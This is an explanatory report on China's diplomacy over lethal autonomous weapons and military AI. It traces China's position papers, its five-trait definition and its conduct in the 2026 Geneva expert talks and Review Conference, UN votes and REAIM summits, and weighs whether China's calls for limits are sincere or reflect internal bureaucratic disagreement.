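# Why China calls for limits on military AI while building it: bureaucratic disagreement, insincerity and other explanations

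## What is the dispute about, and who speaks for China on weapons?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. Since 2016 Chinese diplomats have called for international limits on them, and Chinese officials have warned of an arms race in military artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same years China's armed forces have invested in drone swarms and robotics, and Chinese manufacturers have exported armed drones advertised as having autonomous functions. Much of this is on the public record. The dispute is about why China does both, and whether other governments should accept its proposals as sincere.

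The two policies have sometimes appeared on the same day. In April 2018, a Chinese delegation in Geneva said China wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, noted in a commentary for CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, that the Chinese air force had just released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. She thought the commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. The proposed ban would also have allowed countries to keep developing them, since it covered only their use.

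Gregory Allen, an American analyst, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he judged that China's pursuit and export of increasingly autonomous weapons conflicted with its stated goal of avoiding an arms race. But he did not think this was enough to show that Chinese officials were insincere. He wrote that lamenting an arms race while taking part in it is "a common story in the history of international relations." He found the very narrow definition of an autonomous weapon that China proposed in 2018 more suspicious.

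Allen's caution is logically sound. A government that prefers mutual limits to an open race, but fears above all being the only one to hold back, will call for limits and build weapons until other governments agree to limits. A government that wants no limits, but finds that calling for them easily earns goodwill, will do the same. An outside observer cannot tell the two apart from this conduct and has to look for situations in which they would behave differently.

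### The institutions

"China" in a sentence such as "China supports a ban" can refer to several bodies, and the only superior they all share is at the very top.

| Body | Belongs to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), through its Department of Arms Control | The government | Presents China's position abroad and negotiates treaties |
| Ministry of National Defense (MND) | The government | Speaks for the armed forces in public and to foreign militaries; commands no troops |
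| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | The Communist Party | China's armed forces |
| Central Military Commission (CMC) | The Party, with a state counterpart | Commands the PLA; Xi Jinping is chairman |
| State-owned arms makers | Mostly the government | Design, build and export weapons |

The Department of Arms Control is the body that foreign delegations meet. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it organizes the development of arms control policy and the negotiation of treaties, and works with other departments on particular cases and on compliance. The documents it collects under *Artificial Intelligence Issues* run from a position paper on AI ethics in November 2022 to a cooperation initiative in September 2025, and include an April 2025 submission to the UN on AI in the military domain. These sources show who presents the policy, but not how much say the PLA has in drafting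 it or whether the PLA can remove a line it dislikes. Some texts also come from higher up. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, was issued in the name of the whole government.

Three years after his first report, Allen returned to the PLA's place outside the government in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a commentary for CSIS, another Washington think tank. He explained that the MFA is not a direct counterpart of the US State Department, because it belongs to the government while the PLA belongs to the Party, which makes it hard for the ministry to speak with authority for the military. He had seen the effect himself as director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. During his time there, the US Department of Defense twice asked the Chinese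 military for talks on AI risks. Both times the Chinese side refused to put the subject on the agenda, although Chinese officials were publicly calling for such dialogue during the same period. Allen is the only source for the refusals, which he wrote the US government had not yet publicly acknowledged, but he was well placed to know about them.

Officers close to the CMC have openly said what the PLA wants. Major General Ding Xiangrong, then deputy director of the commission's General Office, told a Beijing security conference in October 2018 that China aimed to narrow the gap with the most advanced militaries by exploiting a revolution in information and "intelligent" technology. The PLA calls the stage of modernization built on AI "intelligentization." The MND's name makes its role easy to overestimate. Even Allen's 2019 report credits it with founding two AI research centers at the National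 University of Defense Technology, which answers to the CMC.

In a statement published by CSIS, Allen says the Chinese military owns and controls some of the firms that export weapons with advertised autonomous functions. When the military controls the exporter, a sale abroad reflects on the PLA as well as on the company. A firm's marketing is still weak evidence of state policy, because salespeople exaggerate. A drone advertised as capable of autonomous strikes may need an operator for most of what it does.

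Xi Jinping heads the Party, the state and the CMC, so the MFA and the PLA both answer to him through separate lines of authority. In August 2026, the authorities removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the CMC, which once had seven members, leaving only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Zhang Shengmin also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces, and the Party promoted him to its Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Xi therefore has the authority to settle any dispute between diplomats and soldiers over autonomous weapons, but it is much less certain that he has ever given the question enough attention to do so.

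### The Geneva talks

China has made its proposals mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols on particular weapons to the treaty. There are five, and any party may propose another, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In December 2016, a CCW review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states draft possible rules on autonomous weapons. The group has been working since 2017. The CCW's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

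The United States, Russia and other military powers used that veto at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate." By 3:30 a.m. on the last night, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes as an advocate of a treaty, but JURIST reports the same result. The GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide afterward whether it will be legally binding.

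The consensus rule makes China's intentions harder to judge. As long as some other state can be relied on to object, a delegation can endorse a treaty in Geneva year after year without its government having to decide whether to sign.

Arms control is also narrower than much of the diplomacy around military AI. It means that states agree to limit or ban developing, testing, holding, selling or using particular weapons, in terms specific enough that one state can accuse another of a breach. Responsible use means that armed forces may have the weapons but should handle them carefully, keep people in charge and obey the existing law of war. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, have mostly been about responsible use. How precise a commitment is doesn't depend on whether it is legally binding.

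In November 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and President Trump had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, the understanding doesn't ban any weapon. An autonomous drone that picks its own targets would probably comply if a general had ordered the operation, so China could keep such a commitment to the letter and still build everything its military has planned.

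### What insincerity would mean

A statement is insincere when the speaker lacks the state of mind it conveys. A claim of fact conveys belief, a promise conveys an intention to keep it, and a proposal conveys a wish to see it succeed. A mismatch between a speaker's words and actions may be evidence of insincerity, sometimes good evidence, but it isn't enough to establish it.

The clearest case of insincerity would be a lie, such as a Chinese official telling the GGE that the PLA had no program for a certain weapon while knowing that it did. Documents or test flights could expose the lie. If the military had not told the official about the program, the official would be mistaken but not lying.

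A promise that a government never intended to keep is harder to detect. It comes to light only after a breach, and even then the government may have meant the promise and later changed its mind. China has so far had few commitments on autonomous weapons that it could break, because the CCW has no protocol on them. Talk of Chinese "cheating" in this field is for now a prediction, usually based on China's conduct under other agreements.

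A government may also advocate a rule that it expects to fail. This can be honest, since small states and campaigners often back hopeless proposals and would be delighted to win. It is dishonest if the government's support depends on the rule failing, so that it would back away if adoption came close. A government may also propose a rule so narrow that it would give up nothing by following it. It may be entirely willing to sign such a rule, and any deceit would lie in letting the audience believe that the rule covers more than it does.

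Ordinary inconsistency involves no deceit. A government may hold two inconsistent policies because separate offices made them, because one is older than the other, or because it wants limits somewhat but wants military parity much more. Most governments could be found inconsistent on arms, so inconsistency is a poor basis for concluding that one of them is lying.

It also matters whose sincerity is in question. A diplomat who reads out instructions in Geneva may believe every word, but that is little evidence of what the people who wrote them believe. The arms control officials at the MFA may want limits and expect to get them, but have no power over the PLA. Xi's intentions would decide whether an agreement lasted, and they are the hardest to observe. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes him calling in Shenzhen for AI to remain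 under human control. He has therefore endorsed the principle publicly, but this doesn't show what he would give up for it.

Lower-ranking people are more candid in private, but their remarks are less authoritative. One senior scholar at a PLA think tank told a closed meeting in 2018 that he favored "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for military robots, and added that AI would be hard to monitor. Allen, who reported the exchange in his CNAS study, also warned there that China's leadership is a large group with diverse views and that any generalization about it oversimplifies. The charge of insincerity matters most to other governments when it is made against the top leadership, and a scholar's opinion, however frank, can neither prove nor refute that charge.

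### Three explanations

**Bureaucratic disagreement** is the explanation that different Chinese bodies pursue different policies and no one has reconciled them. On this account, the diplomats want limits while the PLA and the arms makers want weapons.

Under the **insincerity** explanation, China's leaders call for limits they do not want or do not intend to keep, either to improve China's reputation or to slow its rivals. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2019) said "Something smells" about the Chinese statements in Allen's report.

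One explanation, **conditional preference**, is that China would accept limits if it trusted its rivals to accept them, and is arming itself until then. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* reports that Chinese experts often justify faster work on intelligent weapons by pointing to the American lead. According to a Chinese perspective published by the Arms Control Association (2026), the United States never took China's concerns seriously.

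More than one of these explanations can be true. The MFA might want a treaty for its own sake, Xi might accept one only if Washington did, and the PLA might oppose one on any terms. China may also be keeping some of its wording vague on purpose, a practice called strategic ambiguity. This keeps several policies open, which would suit a government that had not yet decided.

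## What exactly has China asked for?

Between December 2016 and October 2026, China set out its position on autonomous weapons and military AI in about a dozen papers and speeches. None of them is a treaty, and most consist of advice to "countries" in general. They commit China only in that other governments can cite them against it. The exact wording still matters, because China has at different times backed a binding protocol, a ban on use alone and a treaty at some later date, and people who say that "China supports a ban" may mean any of these.

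### From a binding protocol to a ban on use

China made one of its strongest requests first. In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), it backed a "legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", modeled on the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. It thought they could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and it expected that holding anyone accountable would be difficult. It argued that national reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems because the reviews differ from state to state and bind nobody. It also argued that autonomous weapons would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent.

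China's practical requests were modest compared with this argument. Until states found a solution, China wanted them to use the weapons cautiously and, above all, not indiscriminately against civilians. It did not ask anyone to stop developing them, and even noted their military advantage in places with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also said states had to agree on a definition before discussing anything else.

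The laser protocol, adopted in 1995, forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not developing or making them. A protocol with the same terms for autonomous weapons would therefore let China keep developing and making them, but would ban exports of the types it covered.

China's position changed twice in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the 2016 paper with a new one that China had just submitted to the GGE, and found that China had dropped its support for a binding protocol. China now wanted full consideration of how general legal norms apply, and it warned against prejudging the outcome in a way that might impede AI development. A few days later, on April 13, the delegation called for a ban on use through a new CCW protocol.

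The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organizations that wants a full ban, asked the delegation what it meant. Wareham (2018), who coordinated the campaign, writes in *Report on Activities* that the delegates said they supported banning use but not development or production. The campaign still added China to its list of states calling for a ban, which then had 26 names.

A ban on using a weapon still lets a state research, test, build and stockpile it, whereas a ban on development applies from the laboratory stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, bans development, production, stockpiling and use. There is a reasonable case for a narrower ban for software. Code that helps a drone find a lost hiker is not very different from code that helps it find a soldier, so a ban on development would be hard to define and would affect civilian industry.

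But a ban on use would do little to prevent the arms race that Chinese officials warn about, even if every state obeyed it. A government whose neighbor owns thousands of finished autonomous weapons has only the neighbor's word that it won't use them, so it will probably build its own.

### Restraint without a ban

China's next major text was about military AI in general. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), submitted to the CCW's review conference that December, proposed no bans. It called for "relevant weapon systems" to stay under human control and for countries to make efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. It also said countries should avoid the premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences, and should not seek "absolute military advantage."

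Unlike in 2016, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now also asked states for more "self-restraint" in AI research and development. Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, addressed this request to "great powers" in particular when he presented the paper, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. It is hard to see what would violate the request, although on its face it goes further than a ban on use. The ministry named no weapon that states should refrain from developing and no limit they should respect, and it assumed they would go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defense.

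The wording about absolute advantage also applies more to some countries than to others. A military that considers itself behind can spend heavily on catching up without seeking absolute advantage. The United States is the easiest country to accuse of seeking it, and Chinese officials use very similar words when they criticize the United States.

### The five traits

China returned to autonomous weapons as such in August 2022. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed sorting them into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

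- Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a lethal payload to kill.
- Autonomy: from the start of its task to the end, no person intervenes or has control.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, no one has any way to stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets."
- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations."

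In the next paragraph of the paper, China suggested that states could consider a legal instrument, again modeled on the blinding laser protocol, to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics." The proposed ban would therefore not cover a weapon with only four of them.

China had already proposed the same five traits in April 2018 as part of any definition of LAWS, according to a report at the time by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that covers the Geneva talks. Kania immediately pointed out that under this definition, a weapon with a shutdown mechanism, or one able to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, would not technically count as a LAWS. Four years later China used the traits only to identify the worst autonomous weapons and left the general definition open. This was some progress, since China now acknowledged that other autonomous weapons also needed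 rules.

But the rules for the remaining weapons are loose. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the law of war. China left each country to decide on specific measures. It also opposed general prohibitions or restrictions, arguing that they could undermine countries' legitimate defense and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

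Some weapons fall into neither category. A weapon that no one can stop after launch, but which distinguishes between targets and does not learn, lacks two of the five traits, so it doesn't qualify for prohibition. But it isn't acceptable either, because no one can suspend it. China did not explain what should happen to such a weapon. It also introduced the list of traits with the words "include but not limited to," which could mean either that further traits are necessary or that other kinds of weapon might be unacceptable too. A generous reading would allow a wider ban, but the only weapons China has proposed banning by treaty are those with all five traits.

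### A worked example

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Suppose an operator launches one toward enemy lines. Its software looks for vehicles that match a stored library of armored types, picks one and attacks it. The operator can recall the munition at any point before the final dive, and its software does not change after launch. Most people would call this an autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

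| Trait | Does the munition have it? | Would this trait alone put it under the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries a warhead | Yes |
| Autonomy | Disputable: no one approves the target, but someone can intervene for most of the flight | Only if the power to recall it does not count as control |
| Impossibility of termination | No, the operator can recall it | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks only vehicles that match its library | No |
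| Evolution | No, it does not learn after launch | No |

China's ban does not cover a weapon that lacks any one of these traits, and the munition clearly lacks three. It can be recalled, it does not attack indiscriminately, and it does not learn in ways that surprise its makers. If a manufacturer removed only the recall function, the munition would fly in radio silence, choose its own target and be impossible to stop, but it would still fall outside the ban.

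If any one trait were enough for a ban, the munition would be banned simply for being lethal. So would every other armed autonomous weapon, including purely defensive ones, and no major military power would accept that. A more realistic rule would prohibit any lethal weapon that had at least one of the other four traits. Under that rule, the munition would be legal if the power to recall it counted as "control," and illegal if control required a person to approve the target. The version without a recall function would be illegal either way.

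Other definitions cover the munition as it stands. Wareham reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in a briefing note for the April 2018 talks, defined LAWS as systems that operate without meaningful human control over identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. A 2011 entry in the PLA's own dictionary of military terms, quoted by Kania, describes the munition almost exactly. It defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

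The munition could fall outside the ban and still be unsafe or unlawful. It might mistake a bus for an armored carrier, or strike a real carrier next to a crowded market. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that a weapon can miss the five-trait threshold and still fail to distinguish civilians or judge proportionality. China would answer that such a weapon has to meet the conditions for acceptable ones. But under the 2022 proposal, the country that owns the weapon would decide how to meet them.

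Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five traits, since no one could aim it, stop it or predict what it would do. Critics draw conclusions about China's motives from this. The law of war also already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on using such a weapon would make the rule more explicit without prohibiting anything that is lawful today. A ban on developing it would add more, and in 2022 China did write of prohibiting "such weapons systems" without limiting this to their use. But its model was still the laser protocol, which does not ban development.

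### "When the conditions are mature"

After 2022, China's texts became more general. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted to the UN that April, summarized the military part of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as a call for all countries, "especially major countries," to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and applying military AI. The submission repeated the points about human control and absolute military advantage. It also proposed a system for testing and assessing military AI by level of risk, and asked states to improve their domestic laws. It did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but little can be concluded from the omission, because the General Assembly had asked for views on military AI as a whole and China regards the CCW as the place to discuss LAWS.

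China raised the treaty again that October, in a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature." Before that, it says, states should seek consensus on how to characterize the weapons and on the scope of the rules. China had used similar wording, "when conditions are ripe," about a year earlier, in a 2024 statement quoted by the Lieber Institute.

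This order of work makes some sense, since states can't ban something they haven't described, and China had wanted to settle the definition first since 2016. Yet agreeing on definitions and scope is a large part of negotiating a treaty, so requiring consensus on both beforehand means settling much of the treaty before negotiations begin. China also helps to decide when the conditions are mature. Its five-trait threshold, which Mako found unchanged through the 2025 sessions, is one of the issues dividing the GGE, and China could hold to it indefinitely without contradicting its stated position. November's review conference left the legal status of future rules open, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports, so China may use the formula for years.

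China published two more texts in November 2025. In its *Working paper* (2025), addressed to the CCW's members, China hoped that the GGE would make substantive progress "as soon as possible," but did not mention a binding instrument. The government's white paper on arms control has a section on military AI that makes a statement about China's own conduct, which is rare in these texts. It says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race." The same sentence adds that China is advancing its "military intelligence," meaning intelligentization rather than spying, in line with global military trends and its own defense needs. These two claims are compatible only if an arms race means more than building weapons because others are building them.

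In the white paper, China asked for more on space and biological weapons than on military AI. It called a legally binding instrument the "fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space and advocated a binding protocol on biological weapons with an effective verification system. For military AI, it asked for an "international mechanism" and a governance framework based on broad consensus.

The latest statement came on October 8, 2026, from Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that he gave the UN disarmament committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He also said that countries should avoid an AI arms race and should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority." Earlier in the speech,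 he accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority." The article does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it only summarizes the speech, so he may have mentioned one.

### What changed and what stayed the same

China's support for a binding rule came and went, and became more conditional when it returned. Over the same years, China began to ask for restraint in development, though it never asked for a ban on it.

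| Text | On a binding rule for autonomous weapons | On development |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 paper | Backs a protocol on use | Asks for no restraint |
| April 2018 paper | No longer backs a protocol | Warns against impeding AI technology |
| April 13, 2018 statement | Wants a protocol banning use | Excludes it from the ban |
| December 2021 paper | Proposes none | Asks for self-restraint |
| August 2022 paper | States "could consider" banning weapons with all five traits | Asks for self-restraint |
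| 2023 initiative, as summarized in 2025 | Proposes none | Asks for prudence and responsibility |
| April 2025 submission | Proposes none | Asks for prudence and responsibility |
| October 2025 statement | Supports negotiations "when the conditions are mature" | Asks for restraint |
| November 2025 white paper, section on military AI | Proposes none | Rejects an arms race and announces further modernization |

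China's language on human control changed less noticeably. In 2016, China dismissed "meaningful human control" as vague and wanted a strict definition of the human role. Since 2021 it has itself asked for "human control" without giving such a definition. The nearest it has come is requiring that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which a supervisor with a stop button could satisfy without ever seeing the target. Mako describes China as holding to "meaningful human control," but China's 2021, 2022 and 2025 papers leave out the word "meaningful."

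Other parts of China's position hardly changed. China has wanted to settle definitions first since 2016, and the only model it has named for a treaty, in 2016 and again in 2022, is the blinding laser protocol. It has not asked for a ban on developing autonomous weapons in general. It also did not propose letting countries inspect each other's weapons or software in any of its papers on autonomous weapons and military AI from 2016, 2021, 2022 or 2025.

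## How has China acted in negotiations and votes?

China chooses the wording and timing of its own position papers, but in votes and consensus decisions it has had to respond to other governments' wording on a fixed date, often alongside the United States and Russia. None of the texts it considered between 2023 and 2026 was legally binding, so these decisions show only what China would accept without a legal obligation to comply.

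### The General Assembly votes

In November 2025, China abstained on a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The resolution won 156 votes in favor, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so China could have voted yes without changing any of its weapons programs. A government that only wanted a reputation for supporting limits would have had good reason to vote yes.

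China's preference for the CCW may explain the abstention. A majority in the General Assembly can start treaty negotiations over the objections of the major military powers, as it did in 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons, whereas China has a veto in the CCW. China may want to keep the subject there because a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little, or because it wants to be able to block one.

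Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries voted for another resolution on October 29, 2026. That total doesn't show whether China was among them, because the seven additional votes could have come from any of the states that had abstained, opposed the earlier resolution or missed the vote.

### What China asked the experts to change

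From August 31 to September 4, 2026, the GGE held the last session of its three-year mandate. It had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," which could form the basis of a treaty, or of something weaker if states cannot agree on one. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, began with paragraph 25, which describes the weapons the text covers.

The draft described a LAWS as one or more weapons, with connected technology, that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operating the system." Under the draft, a weapon still counts as a LAWS if people have only programmed it with a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. The draft also covered weapons that injure people or damage objects without killing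 anyone.

The United Nations (2026) published an unofficial, machine-made transcript of the opening day. The exact words may be wrong, but China's requests are clear. The Chinese delegate approved of the paragraph's general structure and of the second sentence, which excludes some weapons. He wanted the first sentence deleted because he found it vague and thought it might cover missiles. He also wanted the text to say that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

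Both changes would have made it easier to argue that the loitering munition in the earlier example, which searches for vehicles that match a stored library, is not a LAWS. Under the draft it is one, because the operator has chosen only a set of potential targets. Without the first sentence, its owner could argue that loading the library amounted to determining the group of targets. The owner could also argue that the munition was designed to destroy vehicles, not to kill people, although it would probably kill the crew.

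China's worry about missiles was reasonable. Armed forces have long used "fire-and-forget" missiles, which find their target without further guidance, and Brazil's delegate said the second sentence was written to exclude such weapons. But China wanted to delete the sentence that covers weapons that choose among targets themselves. Pakistan, a close military partner of China, called that sentence "the heart of the paragraph" and warned that without it the description would cover very little.

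On this point China asked for more than the United States or Russia did. Russia's delegate considered the two sentences a careful balance and wanted only a small stylistic change. The American delegate wanted to remove the reference to target characteristics, but only because he thought other words already covered it. China had more support on lethality, which the United States, Russia and India also wanted in the main description. France and Switzerland opposed adding it. India also preferred "designed to," though it said this was not a red line.

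In den Bosch immediately warned against removing parts of the paragraph and was hesitant about making design purpose the test. The blinding laser protocol, China's preferred model, is a precedent for a design test. Switzerland objected that such a test would shift attention from what a weapon can do to what its maker says it is for.

### What China accepted

China did not get either change. On the evening of September 4, shortly before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out the understandings the group had worked from, according to a United Nations transcript. The description depended on what a weapon can do, and the group had "considered and did not adopt" proposals based on the weapon's purpose. A weapon counts as a LAWS if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members of that class to attack, so the loitering munition is covered.

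China could have blocked the report but joined the consensus, accepting a broader description than the one it had asked for. Other governments can now cite that description when they discuss Chinese weapons. The report is dated September 4 because In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock that evening, although The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the agreement on Saturday, September 5.

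The concession was still small. Paragraph 25 is a working description that states may modify later, so China can reopen the question of scope whenever drafting resumes. The elements are also not binding. Turkey joined the same consensus after stating for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

China may also have made a concession on which weapons to ban. According to Nigeria's delegate, the June draft would ban weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and weapons that cannot otherwise comply with the law of war. Any one of these grounds would be enough for a ban, whereas China's own proposal would ban only weapons with all five traits it lists. If the final version kept these grounds, China accepted a wider ban in principle than it had proposed.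 But the law of war already restricts such weapons, so the practical difference may be slight.

Other changes during the week suited China. On September 3, in den Bosch removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. China has never proposed a general ban on making autonomous weapons. However, Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the September report and does not mention China.

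China also stayed out of a group that wanted to go further. On the opening day, Brazil spoke for 39 parties to the CCW, including France, Germany and Pakistan, which considered the June draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. China, Russia and the United States were not among them. China did not take this clear opportunity to support negotiations, though its absence does not prove that it opposed them.

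### The Review Conference

The following week, states met to prepare for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which would decide what the experts should do next. In a short statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, China welcomed the report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and said it hoped states would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus.

Other delegations were much more specific than China. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and said another round of discussion would not settle anything. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. A mandate acceptable to both would have to be vague about whether the goal was a treaty. China's statement did not commit it to either position.

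By the end of October, there were two proposals for a real negotiation. Løvold reported that a group of seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

The conference opened on November 16 and ran into the early hours of November 21. The most direct account of China's position is secondhand. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, says that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol." That wording could mean anything from seeking a protocol to not objecting to one. The same summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that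 resisted being bound by new law. If the summary is accurate, China was closer to accepting a treaty than several American allies.

Campaigners did not single China out as an opponent either. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the head of Stop Killer Robots says that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. Of these, the article names only the United States, Israel and Russia.

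Russia did most of the visible blocking. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats accused Russia of deliberately using up the negotiating time, but thought the American delegates were looking for a consensus statement. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding protocol, and an adviser at Human Rights Watch criticized the US for proposing to spend five years on a mandate.

Løvold describes how supporters of a treaty kept lowering their demands. On Friday they proposed a "framework protocol." Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol," and finally an instrument whose legal force states would decide later. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations.

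Løvold does not mention any Chinese proposal or objection. States did much of this bargaining behind closed doors, so China may have made some that he didn't report. But his account suggests that China was not one of the main obstacles that night.

That is mild evidence in China's favor. If its leaders were determined to prevent any treaty, they might have wanted their delegates to help Russia in case it gave way. But Russia had stated its objections in September, and the United States was widely expected to resist too, so China could express willingness with little risk that anyone would soon ask it to sign. China also joined the final consensus on the weakened mandate.

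### The REAIM summits

No state can veto the voluntary declarations that the REAIM summits produce, so a state that dislikes one can decline to endorse it.

China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's document, a short and very general "call to action" issued in The Hague in February 2023. Gizmodo's *China calls for more international cooperation* reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, used the summit to urge countries to work through the UN instead and to oppose seeking absolute military advantage.

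At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reported that nearly 60 of the nearly 100 participating countries endorsed the blueprint. It was still voluntary, and its principles included human control, which China has called for since 2021.

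The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. This time neither China nor the United States signed. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that officials from 85 countries attended and that the proposed declaration's 20 points covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. China had called for testing and risk assessment in a submission to the UN ten months earlier.

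Israel and Russia also refused, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to concerns that international rules would slow the United States down and that it would have to write them with China.

China's refusal to endorse the blueprint in Seoul is harder to explain simply as a response to American policy. If China mainly wanted the United States to accept the same principles, the blueprint was a modest step toward that. But a voluntary American endorsement would have given the PLA little reassurance. China may also have objected to particular wording, or to strengthening a process that the Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, had started outside the UN.

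### The nuclear statement and talks with Washington

The Seoul blueprint also covered nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning their use, and notes that the White House had previously disclosed that China had refused to make a commitment in this area.

Two months later, China agreed to something similar when Xi and President Biden met in Lima on November 16, 2024. The two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include both points.

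The Seoul text is broader than the Lima statement. Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite data and warns that missiles are on their way. It strongly influences a decision to launch but does not make the decision, so the Lima statement doesn't restrict it. The Seoul text refers to "all actions," which could require people to be involved at that stage too. China may have rejected the Seoul text and accepted the Lima statement because of this difference in scope. It may also have preferred a direct agreement with Washington to a declaration drafted by a large group of states.

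The Lima statement shows that Xi was willing to make at least one commitment on military AI when an American president made it with him. The United States had already adopted the same principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so China did not have to go first. But neither government had announced a plan to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and the statement did not provide for verification.

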